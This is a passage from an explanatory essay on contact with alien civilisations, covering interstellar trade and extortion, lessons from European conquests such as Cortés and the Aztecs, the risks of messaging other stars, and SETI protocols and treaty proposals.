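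They could also trade favours. Perhaps humans care about how animals live everywhere, while aliens want the oldest stars left untouched. If each side gives up 1 per cent of what it could have produced and gets something it values at 5 per cent in return, both gain. This works only because they want different things. Two civilisations with exactly the same aims would already be doing what the other wished. Some differences in values that lower q could therefore do less damage if both civilisations exist and trade than if one replaces the other.

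A trading partner 1,000 light years away would not learn that we had broken a promise until 1,000 years later. This delay might be tolerable for civilisations that plan for billions of years, especially if they could send observers. It would also help if other civilisations watched and refused to deal with cheats.

Threats are a more serious problem. A civilisation that knew how much we hated suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless we gave up our stars. Aliens who cared only about their own kind could make that threat convincingly, but aliens who hated suffering as much as we do could not, because carrying it out would create suffering they also hated. Shared aims would therefore protect us from extortion.

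Trade also requires each side to have something the other can't simply take. Baum and colleagues quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that sea lions are good at balancing balls on their noses, which is partly why we keep them in captivity. Aliens might likewise value some human talent and still not treat humans as trading partners.

### Lessons from human first contacts

According to Counterbalance's *Hostile?*, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that if aliens resemble us, we can expect them to raid, exploit or conquer our planet. Baum and colleagues quote a similar warning from the geographer Jared Diamond, who says humans have killed, infected, enslaved and dissected unfamiliar peoples and apes.

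The comparison with European colonisation has limits. Koberlein, in *Place Your Bets*, points out that Europeans came to the Americas to subjugate and exploit them, while our first contact with aliens would probably be by radio. The Europeans also wanted land and labour that they could get only from the people already living there. Korhonen argues that aliens could get resources more safely at home, and that even in an inhabited system they might prefer the asteroids and gas giants to the Earth.

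Disease is another difference. European diseases were devastating because they had evolved in other humans. Alien microbes might be unable to infect us, though Baum and colleagues think they would probably do enormous damage if they could. They suggest asking aliens about their biology while revealing as little as possible about our own, in case someone used it to make a weapon. That may be prudent, but secrecy like this also makes the other side suspicious.

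Encounters between human civilisations have also involved more than two sides. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of their longtime enemies, the Tlaxcalans. Baum and colleagues think that aliens, like humans, might be divided over how to treat strangers. Some might want to trade with us and others to take our planets, and their treatment of us could change whenever a different group took power. An article on the space blog Centauri Dreams (2011) concludes that human civilisations are neither hostile nor peaceful by nature, and act according to their circumstances.

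The Spanish and the Aztecs belonged to the same species, and both loved their children, enjoyed music and admired courage. These shared values did not prevent the conquest, because too few Europeans cared about the Aztecs' welfare as well as their own. This may be the most useful lesson for judging like-minded aliens, who could share these values with us and still be as dangerous to us as the Spanish were to the Aztecs.

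### Whether to send messages

Some people want to send powerful signals to other stars, hoping for an answer, while others think this could get us killed. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone dangerous already knows about us. Radio and television signals have leaked into space for about a century. If aliens within 100 light years have already picked them up, a deliberate message adds little risk. But these signals are faint, and a strong message repeated for years could reach listeners who would never have noticed the leaked ones.

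Whether sending a greeting is worth the risk also depends on what the aliens who heard it would do, and how bad that would be. As with Tabarrok's risky technologies, the gamble looks better if whoever replaced us would use our resources well, leaving aside the deaths of people alive today. But aliens who killed strangers for sending a greeting might also treat other creatures very badly, so it would be rash to assume they would do nearly as well as we would.

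A strong reason to wait before messaging aliens is that we can send a message later but can't take one back. Supporters of messaging now can reply that each decade of waiting delays the benefits of contact. That delay seems a small loss in exchange for learning more, unless humanity is in danger now and needs advice soon. Even then, a reply from 50 light years away would arrive a century after we sent our message.

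Scientists have agreed more about how to answer a signal than about whether to send one first. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) replaces a version from 2010. Under the declaration, discoverers should have others help check a signal and, once it is confirmed, promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have held consultations. But a footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected aliens, and most of the dispute is about those messages. The declaration is guidance for researchers, and a private group with a powerful transmitter could ignore it.

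Some experts want a treaty on alien contact. *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T* (Axe, 2023) describes a proposal to give an alien probe or institution the legal rights of a human ambassador and to have the United Nations approve every message to it. John Traphagan, who studies first contact at the University of Texas, told Axe that the most likely bad outcome is a race between countries to profit from the contact, which could escalate into a nuclear conflict. Humans could therefore destroy themselves even if the aliens meant no harm.
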